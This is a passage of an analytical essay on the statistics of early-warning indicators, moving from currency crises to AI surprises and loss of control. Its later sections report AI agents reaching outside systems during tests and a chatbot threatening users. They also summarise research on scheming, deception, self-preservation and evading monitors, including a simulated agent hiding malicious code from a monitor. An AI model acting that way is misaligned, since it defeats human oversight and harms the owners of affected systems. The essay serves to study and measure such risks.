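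The teams also studied different countries. Rose and Spiegel left out most poor countries, while Frankel and Saravelos had currency data for 156 countries but output data for only about 60. The choice of countries can change the results considerably. When Rose and Spiegel tested six causes together, the current account had a significant effect on growth in the full sample, but the effect almost disappeared in the smaller groups. In the same kind of test, even the rise in share prices was insignificant for all seven measures of severity.

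Rose and Spiegel's most consistent predictor in 2008–09 was loose regulation of credit markets, which was associated with worse outcomes. When they tested it on the global slowdowns of 1991–92 and 2001–02, the link often reversed. People reacting to the indicator can't explain this, because both slowdowns came before anyone had found the pattern. Either the causes differed between episodes or the 2008–09 result was partly luck.

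Frankel and Saravelos have the better evidence on whether an old indicator can survive, because they emphasised indicators that the earlier literature had identified, whereas the Bundesbank study's good result for 2007 and 2008 came from indicators picked afterwards. However, Frankel and Saravelos chose the crisis dates with hindsight. Both teams also knew that a global crisis had happened and asked only which countries suffered. A country with few reserves in 2007 may have had few in 2003 as well, so their results don't show that reserves would have given a timely warning.

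### When a warning changes the outcome

Berg and Pattillo note that a government or its creditors might respond to a signal and avoid the crisis. They expect policymakers to respond most to the obvious indicators from the last crisis, so a warning system that works at first might stop working after publication. A bad reading can instead bring on a crisis if investors watch the indicator so closely that they sell in response.

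Bussière calls the first problem an "impossibility theorem", because a warning can't both come true and prevent the crisis it predicts. The invented record of 600 country-years shows how this affects an indicator's scores. Suppose the indicator's 18 good signals came before nine crises, one in each of the two preceding years, and it missed the other six crises.

| | Nobody reacts | Governments avert three of the nine crises | Governments avert all nine |
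|---|---|---|---|
| Good signals | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| False alarms | 57 | 63 | 75 |
| Pre-crisis years without a signal | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Precision | 24% | 16% | 0% |

In the last column, the indicator has prevented nine crises, but anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that it was worthless.

Bussière doubts that this happens often. Officials have to trust the model, and their trust fades as they forget past crises. After the early 2000s there were few currency crises, and many institutions moved their researchers to other work. Officials must also be willing to act. Raising interest rates or borrowing reserves has an immediate cost, while nobody sees the crisis that was prevented, so governments tend to put off reforms when an election is near.

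If officials reacted on a large scale, there should be fewer crises, the indicators should show healthier readings, and the model shouldn't explain the crises that remain. Bussière sees some signs of this. Many countries built up reserves in the 2000s, and some with large reserves still came under pressure in late 2008. But countries also accumulate reserves for other reasons, such as holding down their exchange rates. The usual indicators also had some success in 2008, so officials' reactions can't have removed all their value.

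### Why the response has to be on record

Without a record of what governments did, an indicator's defenders can explain away almost any failure as the result of governments reacting to the indicator. If no crisis follows a signal, they can claim that policy prevented one. If a crisis comes without a signal, they can claim that officials had improved the indicator's reading without removing the danger, perhaps by borrowing reserves.

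Boonman and colleagues mention that a false alarm may reflect a policy that worked. That may be true in a particular case, but the claim needs evidence from the time. For each signal, someone should record who received the warning, what they changed and when. The indicator's builder should also decide beforehand what counts as a response, because otherwise almost any budget or interest rate decision could be counted as one afterwards.

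Analysts can use the record to compare the warnings that governments acted on with the ones they ignored. Suppose an indicator gives 40 separate warnings, and governments act on 15 of them. Crises follow 3 of those 15 (20%) and 10 of the other 25 (40%). If the base rate is 5%, the crisis rate after ignored warnings shows that the indicator still works, and the lower rate after the other warnings suggests that acting helped. If crises had followed only about 5% of the ignored warnings, government action would be a poor explanation for the indicator's failure.

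Even with a good record, there are so few warnings that the gap between 20% and 40% could easily be due to chance. Governments also don't choose at random when to act. If they act mainly when the danger is greatest, the comparison understates how much acting helps. But it may overstate the benefit if the most capable governments act most often, because they might have avoided a crisis anyway.

Bussière suggests making the forecast conditional, so that it predicts a crisis only if nobody takes a particular action. This is more accurate, but it can be tested directly only when nobody takes that action. He also suggests keeping warnings confidential to avoid frightening investors. In that case, someone independent should hold a dated copy so that outsiders can later check any claim that a warning worked.

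### Comparing returns before and after publication

Research on share returns offers a way to separate overfitting from reaction. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 company characteristics that earlier research had linked to future returns. For each one, they measured the return from buying the shares it ranked highest and betting against those it ranked lowest. They compared these returns across three periods: the original study's sample, the interval between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication.

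Average returns were 26% lower in the interval before publication than in the original sample, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 1% a month would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%. Most investors didn't yet know about the finding in the interval, but some may have read early drafts, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting. They attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research.

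Changed causes could also lower returns over time, but a general change in the market would affect all the predictors at about the same date. Reaction would affect each predictor after its own publication, and the studies appeared in different years. McLean and Pontiff also found that returns fell less where the shares were costly to trade. Reaction would produce this pattern, because high costs discourage investors from exploiting a finding.

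The method is much harder to use with crises, because the interval before publication may contain none. For the signals approach, whose original data ended in 1995, the interval contained essentially one wave of crises. Suppose an indicator's true detection rate fell by 26%, from 60% to 44%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, a researcher would need about 80 independent crises in the interval alone, more than Berg and Pattillo had in 25 years of data.

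Adding more indicators doesn't solve this problem, because dozens of crisis indicators tested on 2008 all share the same event, while predictors of share returns produce a new result every month. The size of the fall after publication also doesn't carry over from share-return predictors to crisis indicators. Investors can profit at once from a published pattern, but officials face costs and political resistance when they act on a warning.

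The comparison is more practical with frequent outcomes, such as the failure of individual banks. It can also use a continuous measure such as pressure on a currency, which can be measured every month, even without a crisis, though the readings aren't independent. In either case the builder needs to record when the original data ended, when the first draft circulated and when officials began to use the indicator.

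## What a handful of past AI surprises can and cannot show

Economists who study currency crises complain of having too few cases, but anyone who wants an indicator for the next surprising development in AI has far fewer. The studies of currency and banking crises don't discuss AI, so applying their lessons to it is reasoning by analogy. The analogy may fail in places because AI systems aren't economies, but the statistical limits of small samples apply to both.

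### What counts as a surprise

People use the word for an AI system that does something few expected, for an incident that causes or threatens harm, and for a forecast that turns out wrong. Here are some events that come readily to mind under each meaning:

| Meaning | Events |
|---|---|
| Unexpected capability | The language model GPT-3 picks up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt (2020); OpenAI's o3 does well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles designed to resist memorisation (2024) |
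| Incident | Microsoft's chatbot Tay posts abuse (2016); its Bing chatbot threatens users (2023); AI agents reach outside systems during tests (2026) |
| Failed forecast | AlphaGo beats a Go champion years ahead of many predictions (2016); a language model scores 50% on a set of competition mathematics problems (2022) |

The lists are short and have no event in common, though some events could be moved to another list. The o3 result, for example, also beat many people's expectations. Someone else would make different lists, because people compile them mostly from memory and tend to remember events that made the news or turned out to matter. Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on press reports. Hardly anyone records the months in which a new model did roughly what people expected, although a scoring table has to include those months to count false alarms.

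A stricter definition avoids some of this by counting a dated event as an AI surprise only if forecasts recorded beforehand gave it a low probability, such as less than 10%. Written forecasts exist for the 2022 mathematics score. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that professional forecasters had expected the best score to be about 13% by the middle of that year. Most of the other events had no comparable forecast, so the stricter definition shortens the list further.

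*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked. It found that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well forecasters are doing. It also describes two surveys of AI researchers, a year apart, in which the median predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Opinion changed a lot between the surveys, but neither forecast has failed yet because neither date has arrived.

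Even perfect forecasters will sometimes be surprised. If they correctly give 80 events a 5% chance each, four will happen on average. No indicator should be expected to warn of those four, because the forecasts were correct.

The date of a surprise can be uncertain too. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a later test in the same series, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built by a team at Duke University. A harness is software that manages what a model sees and remembers. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The capability on the first game could date from the model's release or from the day someone found the right harness, and the choice shifts the whole warning window.

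### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Some surprises may have been gradual improvements that looked sudden because of how researchers scored them. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. They collected tasks on which scores stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities really arrive like this, extrapolating from smaller models' scores gives no warning.

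Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule produced many of these jumps. Under exact matching, for instance, an answer earns credit only if every symbol is right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a ten-symbol answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
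|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a ten-symbol answer counts only when every symbol is right, raising accuracy per symbol from 50% to 70% barely changes the score, while raising it from 80% to 99% takes the score from 11% to 90%. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how many symbols were wrong, performance improved much more smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. The researchers also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

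This doesn't mean every jump is an illusion. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether exact matching explained the jumps, and pointed out that steep rises also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where it doesn't apply. Users also often need the whole answer to be right. A program that adds up an invoice is useless if it usually gets one digit wrong, so its usefulness can rise suddenly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly.

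Later research supports parts of both views. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared task scores with training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with a gradual scoring rule. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to particular wrong answers.

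ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule can make scores jump even when a system improves gradually. A system's score on a level is the square of its efficiency, which is the number of actions a typical successful person needed divided by the number the system used. Testers also stop an attempt at about five times the human number. A system that would need ten times as many actions as a person therefore scores nothing, and it still scores nothing if it improves to six times, but going from twice as many to the same number raises its score from 25% to 100%. The designers squared the efficiency to separate near-human play from much clumsier play, which is sensible for a leaderboard. Someone compiling a list of surprises could use a gradual measure, such as the number of actions, to see whether the system itself had changed suddenly.

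### Four surprises and 40 measures

Suppose someone building a warning indicator picks four surprises and collects 40 candidate measures, such as benchmark scores, spending on data centres and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). Assume that none of the measures is related to the surprises and that each has an independent 50% chance of rising before each surprise. The chance that a given measure will rise before all four is 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16. On average, 2.5 of the 40 measures will therefore have a perfect record by chance.

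That is the same problem as a search through dozens of currency indicators, with fewer cases to expose the lucky ones. But AI data make it worse, because many of the series grow steadily:

| How often each measure rises | Chance that it rises before all four surprises | Expected number among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 6% | 2.5 |
| 70% of the time | 24% | 10 |
| 90% of the time | 66% | 26 |
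| 95% of the time | 81% | 33 |

If each measure rises 90% of the time, the builder will find about 26 that rose before every known surprise. About as many would have risen before four dates chosen at random.

Growth in compute, scores or spending before a surprise is weak evidence that the growth was a warning, because these measures also rise in close to 90% of the months that no surprise follows. Even if such a measure rose before every surprise, its noise-to-signal ratio would be about 0.9. If surprises follow 5% of months, a rise in the measure increases the estimated risk only from 5% to about 5.5%.

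The four successes are weaker evidence for a measure chosen in advance if a worthless measure would often have risen anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the measure is a perfect detector, which always rises before a surprise, and a 90% chance that it is worthless. If a worthless measure would rise half the time, the four successes increase the 10% to 64%. If it would rise 90% of the time, they increase it only to 14%.

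Sarma and colleagues consider compute a genuine predictor because its growth follows from the economics of hardware. They may well be right about where capabilities are heading over several years, and more compute is probably one of the causes. But compute also grew in the months without surprises, so its growth isn't evidence that a surprise is close. Their advice to combine several imperfect signals has a similar limit, because when spending, compute and scores all rise together, they may reflect a single trend.

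The builder can remove much of the trend by counting a signal only when a measure grows unusually fast compared with its own history. If only the fastest 10% of quarters count, the expected number of worthless measures that signal before all four surprises falls from 26 to 0.004. But this test needs a history long enough to establish what is unusual. Ten quarters contain only one in the fastest 10%, and data revisions can change which quarter that is.

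### AI measurements are revised too

An AI model's published score can later change even if the model stays the same. One of the most widely used measures is the 50% time horizon from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after expanding its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and changing its testing software.

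| Model | Old horizon, minutes | New horizon, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days in the old estimates to 131 days in the new ones. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs. The new estimates generally lie within the old margins of error, but those margins are wide.

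An indicator might signal when METR's longest time-horizon estimate for any AI model passes three hours. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates the first estimate for GPT-5 to 6 August 2025. That estimate was 138 minutes, too short to trigger the signal. The signal would have come on 19 December, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5, the first model with an estimate above three hours at the time. But the January 2026 figures put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, so a backtest that uses them dates the signal to August, more than four months before anyone could have seen it.

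METR then found a mistake in its method. It estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against task length, and a penalty in the fitting procedure made the curves too shallow. METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that this tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. It would therefore also have exaggerated the growth between them. The correction on 3 March reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If GPT-5's horizon had fallen by the full 20%, it would have been 171 minutes, and the backtest's August signal would have disappeared again.

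The same analysis shows how much the figures for the strongest models depend on small choices. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When it recalculated the horizon as though the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve of success rate against task length, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public gave about 7 hours. One of the main researchers behind the measure wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

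A statistical office can usually recalculate old GDP from its records, but METR can't run its new tasks on a model that its developer has withdrawn. Partly for this reason, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, and its trend since 2019 combines old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest. METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. A quarter without a new high may only mean that METR hadn't yet tested the best model.

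Faulty questions can cause larger revisions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. A notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026. Together these were 42% of the original 350.

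Suppose a model solves 60% of sound problems and gets no credit on faulty ones, which make up 40% of the old set. It would score 36% on the old set and 60% on the corrected one, so a backtest that joined the two scores would show a jump of 24 percentage points even though the model hadn't changed. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model would still have received credit on some faulty problems.

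Testing conditions had already changed in November 2025, when Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they process) for each problem, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. A chart that included the older scores would therefore compare weak models under the old limit with strong ones under the new limit, and some of the apparent progress could come from the higher limit.

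The rescoring of ARC-AGI-3 had a small effect in percentage points but changed which model led. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize replaced the second-best human player with the median player as the standard for each level, and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the net effect at about half a percentage point, which is more than the leading models had scored. In the paper's first version, from March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In the April version, Opus led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. The result of a test of which company was ahead at the release would therefore depend on the version used. The new scoring may not explain the whole change, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* lists new versions of several games on the same date.

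Benchmark errors can also make progress appear to stall. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes a set of tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If correct solutions failed on all 82, a perfect programmer would score only 84%. Someone running a backtest could then mistake this ceiling for a slowdown in AI progress.

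OpenAI selected the audit's cases by their outcome, choosing problems that o3 often failed. The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, and the audit would have missed most tests that let a wrong solution pass. Scores from different dates may not be comparable either. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its own testing software in February 2026.

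Some of these organisations have made an honest backtest possible. METR still publishes its original estimates, and Epoch has kept the old FrontierMath page.

### Several surprises with one cause

The calculation assumed that the four surprises were independent. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached outside systems during misconfigured tests, and the incidents at Meta and Google involved the same testing partner. Someone who lists these incidents as separate surprises may be counting one weakness in testing several times. Counting each crisis in the wave of European debt crises separately raises the same problem.

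When surprises happen close together, a measure that was rising before one was probably rising before the others. Here is what that does to the 40 worthless measures:

| How the four surprises fall | Expected number with a perfect record, if each rises half the time | If each rises 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate dates | 2.5 | 26 |
| Two clusters | 10 | 32 |
| One cluster | 20 | 36 |

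Unexpected capabilities also cluster. On one day in December 2024, OpenAI announced surprising scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath for a single model, o3. ARC Prize credits progress on its puzzles in that period to models that reason at length before answering, an approach other developers also adopted. Surprises at different companies over the following year could therefore share one technical cause.

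Disclosure can make unrelated incidents look clustered. If one company's report prompts others to search their records, several old incidents may become public within weeks. To someone building an indicator who dates incidents by disclosure, they would appear to have happened together, and any measure that happened to be high that month would seem to have predicted them all.

The remedy is to group the surprises by cause before looking at any indicator, and to count each group once. Deciding which events belong together takes judgement, since almost any two AI incidents have something in common. Someone who builds an indicator and groups the events after seeing its scores can make it look more accurate by counting several misses as one while counting each success separately.

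### When a few cases are better than none

Officials could reasonably reply that they can't wait for 70 surprises before they pay attention to warnings. A few cases are better than none when someone named the measure before the surprises, the measure rarely signals, and the surprises had separate causes. A worthless measure that signals in 10% of quarters has only a 0.4% chance of signalling before at least three of four independent surprises, so three successes would be fairly strong evidence. But if the builder found the measure by trying 40 independent candidates of this kind, the chance that at least one would do as well is about 14%.

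A few cases are more useful for rejecting an indicator than for proving that it works. If an indicator is claimed to catch 90% of surprises but misses three out of four, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a 90% indicator would miss that many only 0.4% of the time. Catching four out of four proves much less, because an indicator that catches just 47% of surprises would do so about 5% of the time.

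The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the detection rate because quiet months are plentiful. A five-year record with four surprises and a one-month warning window has up to 56 quiet months. If an indicator signals in 20% of them and the months are independent, the standard error of the false-alarm rate is about 5 percentage points. The standard error of a 75% detection rate based on four surprises is about 22 points. So someone who keeps a full record of quiet months can soon discard indicators that signal all the time, even if there are too few surprises to identify a good one.

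One case can also be enough to justify a precaution. If engineers trace an agent's escape from a test to a configuration mistake, they can look for the same mistake in other tests without knowing how often it leads to an incident. An official who wants to estimate the probability of another incident within a year still needs many more cases or a different kind of evidence.

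## Designing an AI warning indicator that can be checked

Several groups have proposed warning indicators for AI. If a group chose an indicator because of a past event, that event can't also count as evidence for the indicator, so only other events can test it.

### Indicators from a causal account

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed looking for the few advances that make many others possible. They called these canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Experts first name milestones on the way to some large change, then draw a graph in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones with arrows leading to many others. For example, memory would be the canary if improving it helped AI systems to plan, use tools and learn on the job, while better planning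 helped only with tool use.

Cremer and Whittlestone advised asking experts only about what they know. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone.

This approach states the indicator and the reason for it in advance, so later events can test it. But Cremer and Whittlestone still draw on past events to support it. As evidence that some advances unlock others, they cite multi-layered learning methods, which arguably led to fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. That example is easy to pick in hindsight, and a fair count would include methods that once looked just as fundamental but produced no such progress. The graph also needs dates, because an advance can be a canary whether it comes three months or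 30 years before the change.

The 2021 paper described the method as a prototype and illustrated it with two cases, the political effects of language models and progress towards machines that outperform people at every task. An earlier version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), reported a first trial on the second case. The 2021 paper reappeared as a book chapter in 2024. Nobody can yet score the canaries for the second case, because the event they are meant to warn of hasn't happened.

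A causal account can also start from the controls around an AI system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt a method that safety engineers use in other industries. Analysts describe a system as a controller, the process it controls, and the sensors and actuators that connect them, then examine how each part could fail. One factor that can lead to loss of control is delay. If an agent can delete a database in a minute and its human supervisor sees the log an hour later, the supervisor can't prevent the deletion, whatever the agent's goals. Anyone running such a system could measure that delay today. Barrett and colleagues concede that there can be no evidence yet on whether their framework would apply to far more capable AI.

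### Thresholds and expert lists

AI developers usually start from the harm they fear. According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading companies' safety frameworks tighten protections when a model shows a specific dangerous capability, whether or not the model is on sale. These capability thresholds rest on threat models, which describe how a harm could happen and what an attacker or an AI system would need to cause it.

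A threat model can be built without past catastrophes, so a threshold based on it is less likely to be fitted to them, but there are also none to test it on. Testers can check only the earlier links in the threat model, such as whether people with access to the AI model do better at a dangerous task than people without it. Sarma and colleagues note that even a proven capability may not favour attackers much, because they also face practical barriers.

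Sarma and colleagues built their own list around the questions on which forecasters disagree:

| Domain | What to watch | Disputed question |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Scores on benchmarks that resist memorisation | Are current methods enough for general reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks that AI largely performs | Will AI speed up its own development? |
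| Economic usefulness | Adoption and productivity | How quickly do new capabilities change the economy? |
| Investment in compute | Cost of training runs, and the gains from spending more | Will larger training runs keep paying off? |
| Security-sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous tasks | When does knowledge become practical ability? |

The list is meant to guide regular assessment, not to set off automatic responses when a system meets one of its entries. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated hard benchmarks, and no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute what they mean once a system crosses them, and the right response depends on the circumstances.

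This is good advice about responses, but an indicator without a threshold never signals, so nobody can count its hits or false alarms. Sarma and colleagues do suggest concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI largely automating more than half of AI research. A rule could require officials to hold a review within two weeks of a threshold being crossed, but let them decide how to respond. Testers could then score the signal without anyone committing to a policy in advance.

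### Indicators from observed behaviour

Two proposals from 2026 start from what AI systems have already done. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which list possible signs of a threat and then watch for them. Here the threat is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and drift in a model's behaviour over time. The researchers drew mainly on four closed expert meetings in 2025, along with interviews and two simulated crises. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about the work, one of them said they wanted to observe what is happening instead of debating hypotheticals.

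They report that all seven behaviours had already appeared. That makes the list realistic, but the presence of a behaviour alone can no longer serve as a signal. They therefore grade the evidence from level 0, with no indicators observed, to level 5, where controls have failed and harm is widespread. The scale would be hard to score. Several research findings about the same indicator are enough for level 2, so the level can rise because more researchers are looking, even if AI systems haven't changed. Levels 4 and 5 include harm that has already occurred, so those levels partly measure the event the scale is supposed to predict.

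Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, turned observed behaviour into a number. They drew three factors from theories of human behaviour and crime: a motive that conflicts with what people want, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They divided these into 13 aspects. The five motives, which include self-preservation and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety), came from predicted failures and behaviour already seen in language models. The three capabilities came from developers' safety frameworks, and the five kinds of evasion came from ways monitoring could fail.

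Models receive a score from 0 to 1 on each aspect, based on 29 tasks in all. Huang and colleagues average the scores within each factor and multiply the results:

risk score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion scores 0.096, the product of the three. A model with no ability to evade monitoring therefore scores 0, however capable it is. The tested models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

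Huang and colleagues then ran 400 simulated cases in which an agent could pursue a harmful aim. A case counted as a failure if the agent achieved the aim and a monitoring model didn't notice. Across 13 AI models, the correlation between risk score and failure rate was 0.84. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and it should be wider because five of the 13 belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen. When they compared individual scenarios rather than model averages, the correlation was 0.57, so the score explained about a third of the variation.

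The simulations also overlap with the score, because every scenario combines one aspect from each factor. In one scenario, the instructions told the agent to hide a copy of malicious code before deleting the original. A model that evades a monitor in one set of exercises will probably do so in a similar set. The test therefore supports the score as a summary of behaviour in such exercises, but it gives much weaker evidence about trouble elsewhere. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations are needed. A stronger test would keep the tasks and the formula unchanged, score the next dozen models released, and compare the scores with incidents that other people record.

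### Writing the indicator down

The general rules for a fair test of a currency model apply here too, but AI makes some of the choices harder. Suppose an independent evaluator wants an indicator for incidents in which AI agents break into outside computer systems. Before taking the first reading, the evaluator could write this record:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent gains unauthorised access to a computer outside its permitted environment, and the computer's owner confirms it |
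| Warning window | Three months |
| Reason | Agents that try to get round restrictions more often will succeed more often |
| Threshold | Agents try in more than 2% of test runs |
| Data source | 500 fixed tasks, run every quarter on the newest model from each of four named developers |
| Data vintages | Dated copies of the tasks, software and results, kept by a third party |
| Log | Every signal, who received it, what they changed and when |
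| Review date | Two years after the start |

The event is probably the hardest entry to define. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of loss of control, and they warn that people may raise false alarms over lesser incidents or fail to recognise real early signs. One US Senate bill includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that definition would make loss of control an everyday event. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control.

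Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction, so no indicator could ever have a track record of predicting it. The invented event is narrow enough that its occurrences can be counted, but it covers only one way of losing control. Requiring the owner's confirmation excludes rumours, but it also excludes break-ins that nobody notices.

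A longer warning window gives officials more time to act, but it also makes a warning more likely to be right by chance. If incidents happen at random about once a year, any 12-month window has a 63% chance of containing at least one, compared with 22% for a three-month window. The window should therefore be no longer than officials need to respond.

Writing down why an indicator should work commits the evaluator to whether a rise or a fall counts as a warning, and shows when the indicator should fail. If developers improve their containment, for example, agents may try to breach it more often but succeed less. But a persuasive explanation can also lead people to trust an indicator that has no track record.

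Fixing the threshold and the data source stops the evaluator from choosing a more flattering version later. The 2% threshold is close to a guess, though, because there is so little experience to base it on. A low threshold is acceptable if a signal leads only to a review, but it would be reckless if a signal automatically halted a product. One of the named developers may also withdraw access, so the record should include a rule for missing readings.

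Archiving every version of the data is an easy way to protect against revisions like those that moved GPT-5's time horizon across a threshold. The main danger is that the tasks will leak into training data, so the third party has to restrict access to them. A log of responses to warnings helps to distinguish a false alarm from a warning that led someone to fix the problem. Companies may be reluctant to contribute to the log if it shows that they ignored a signal, but delaying its publication could make them more willing.

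The biggest drawback of freezing an indicator is that the technology may advance until the indicator is no longer informative. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%, while human experts scored about 90%. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86%. An indicator that signalled whenever the best score was above 80% would have been off in 2020 and permanently on by 2023.

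The evaluator can replace an outdated test at the review date, but the new test starts with no record of hits and misses. Running both tests on the same models for a year would show how their readings compare, but the old test's record still wouldn't count as the new test's. Replacing a test earlier is reasonable if the evaluator stated the condition in advance, such as every model scoring above 95%. Otherwise the evaluator could use a run of misses as a reason to start again.

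### How little a perfect record proves

Suppose the indicator signals before each of the first four incidents. As with the four AI surprises, this record is compatible with a true detection rate of only 47%. This is a one-sided 95% limit, meaning that a lower true rate would produce four hits out of four less than 5% of the time. For *n* events without a miss, the limit is

lowest compatible detection rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

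For *n* quiet quarters without a false alarm, the same reasoning gives an upper limit:

highest compatible false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Events without a miss, or quiet quarters without a false alarm | Lowest detection rate | Highest false-alarm rate per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 8 | 69% | 31% |
| 12 | 78% | 22% |
| 14 | 81% | 19% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
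| 59 | 95% | 5% |

An indicator must detect 14 incidents without a miss to show a detection rate of at least 80%, which would take about 14 years at one incident a year. It needs 22 incidents if it misses one, and 30 if it misses two. Even if it raises no false alarms in twelve quiet quarters, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 22% a quarter. At that rate, it would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of quiet years.

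Over four years with four incidents and 12 quiet quarters, the indicator makes no errors, so its observed precision is 100%. If its true hit rate and false-alarm rate were both at their limits, its precision over the same mix of quarters would be 42%. This is a pessimistic case, because an indicator with those rates would have only a 1 in 400 chance of producing such a record.

All these limits are valid only if the indicator was chosen without using the events being counted, so the count has to start with the first incident after the evaluator finalized the indicator.

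The events and the quiet quarters also need to be independent. If all four incidents shared one cause, they would count as one event, and the lower limit would drop from 47% to 5%. If each developer keeps the same model for a year, the readings may barely change between quarters. Twelve quiet quarters could then count as only three independent readings, and the upper limit on false alarms would rise from 22% to 63%.

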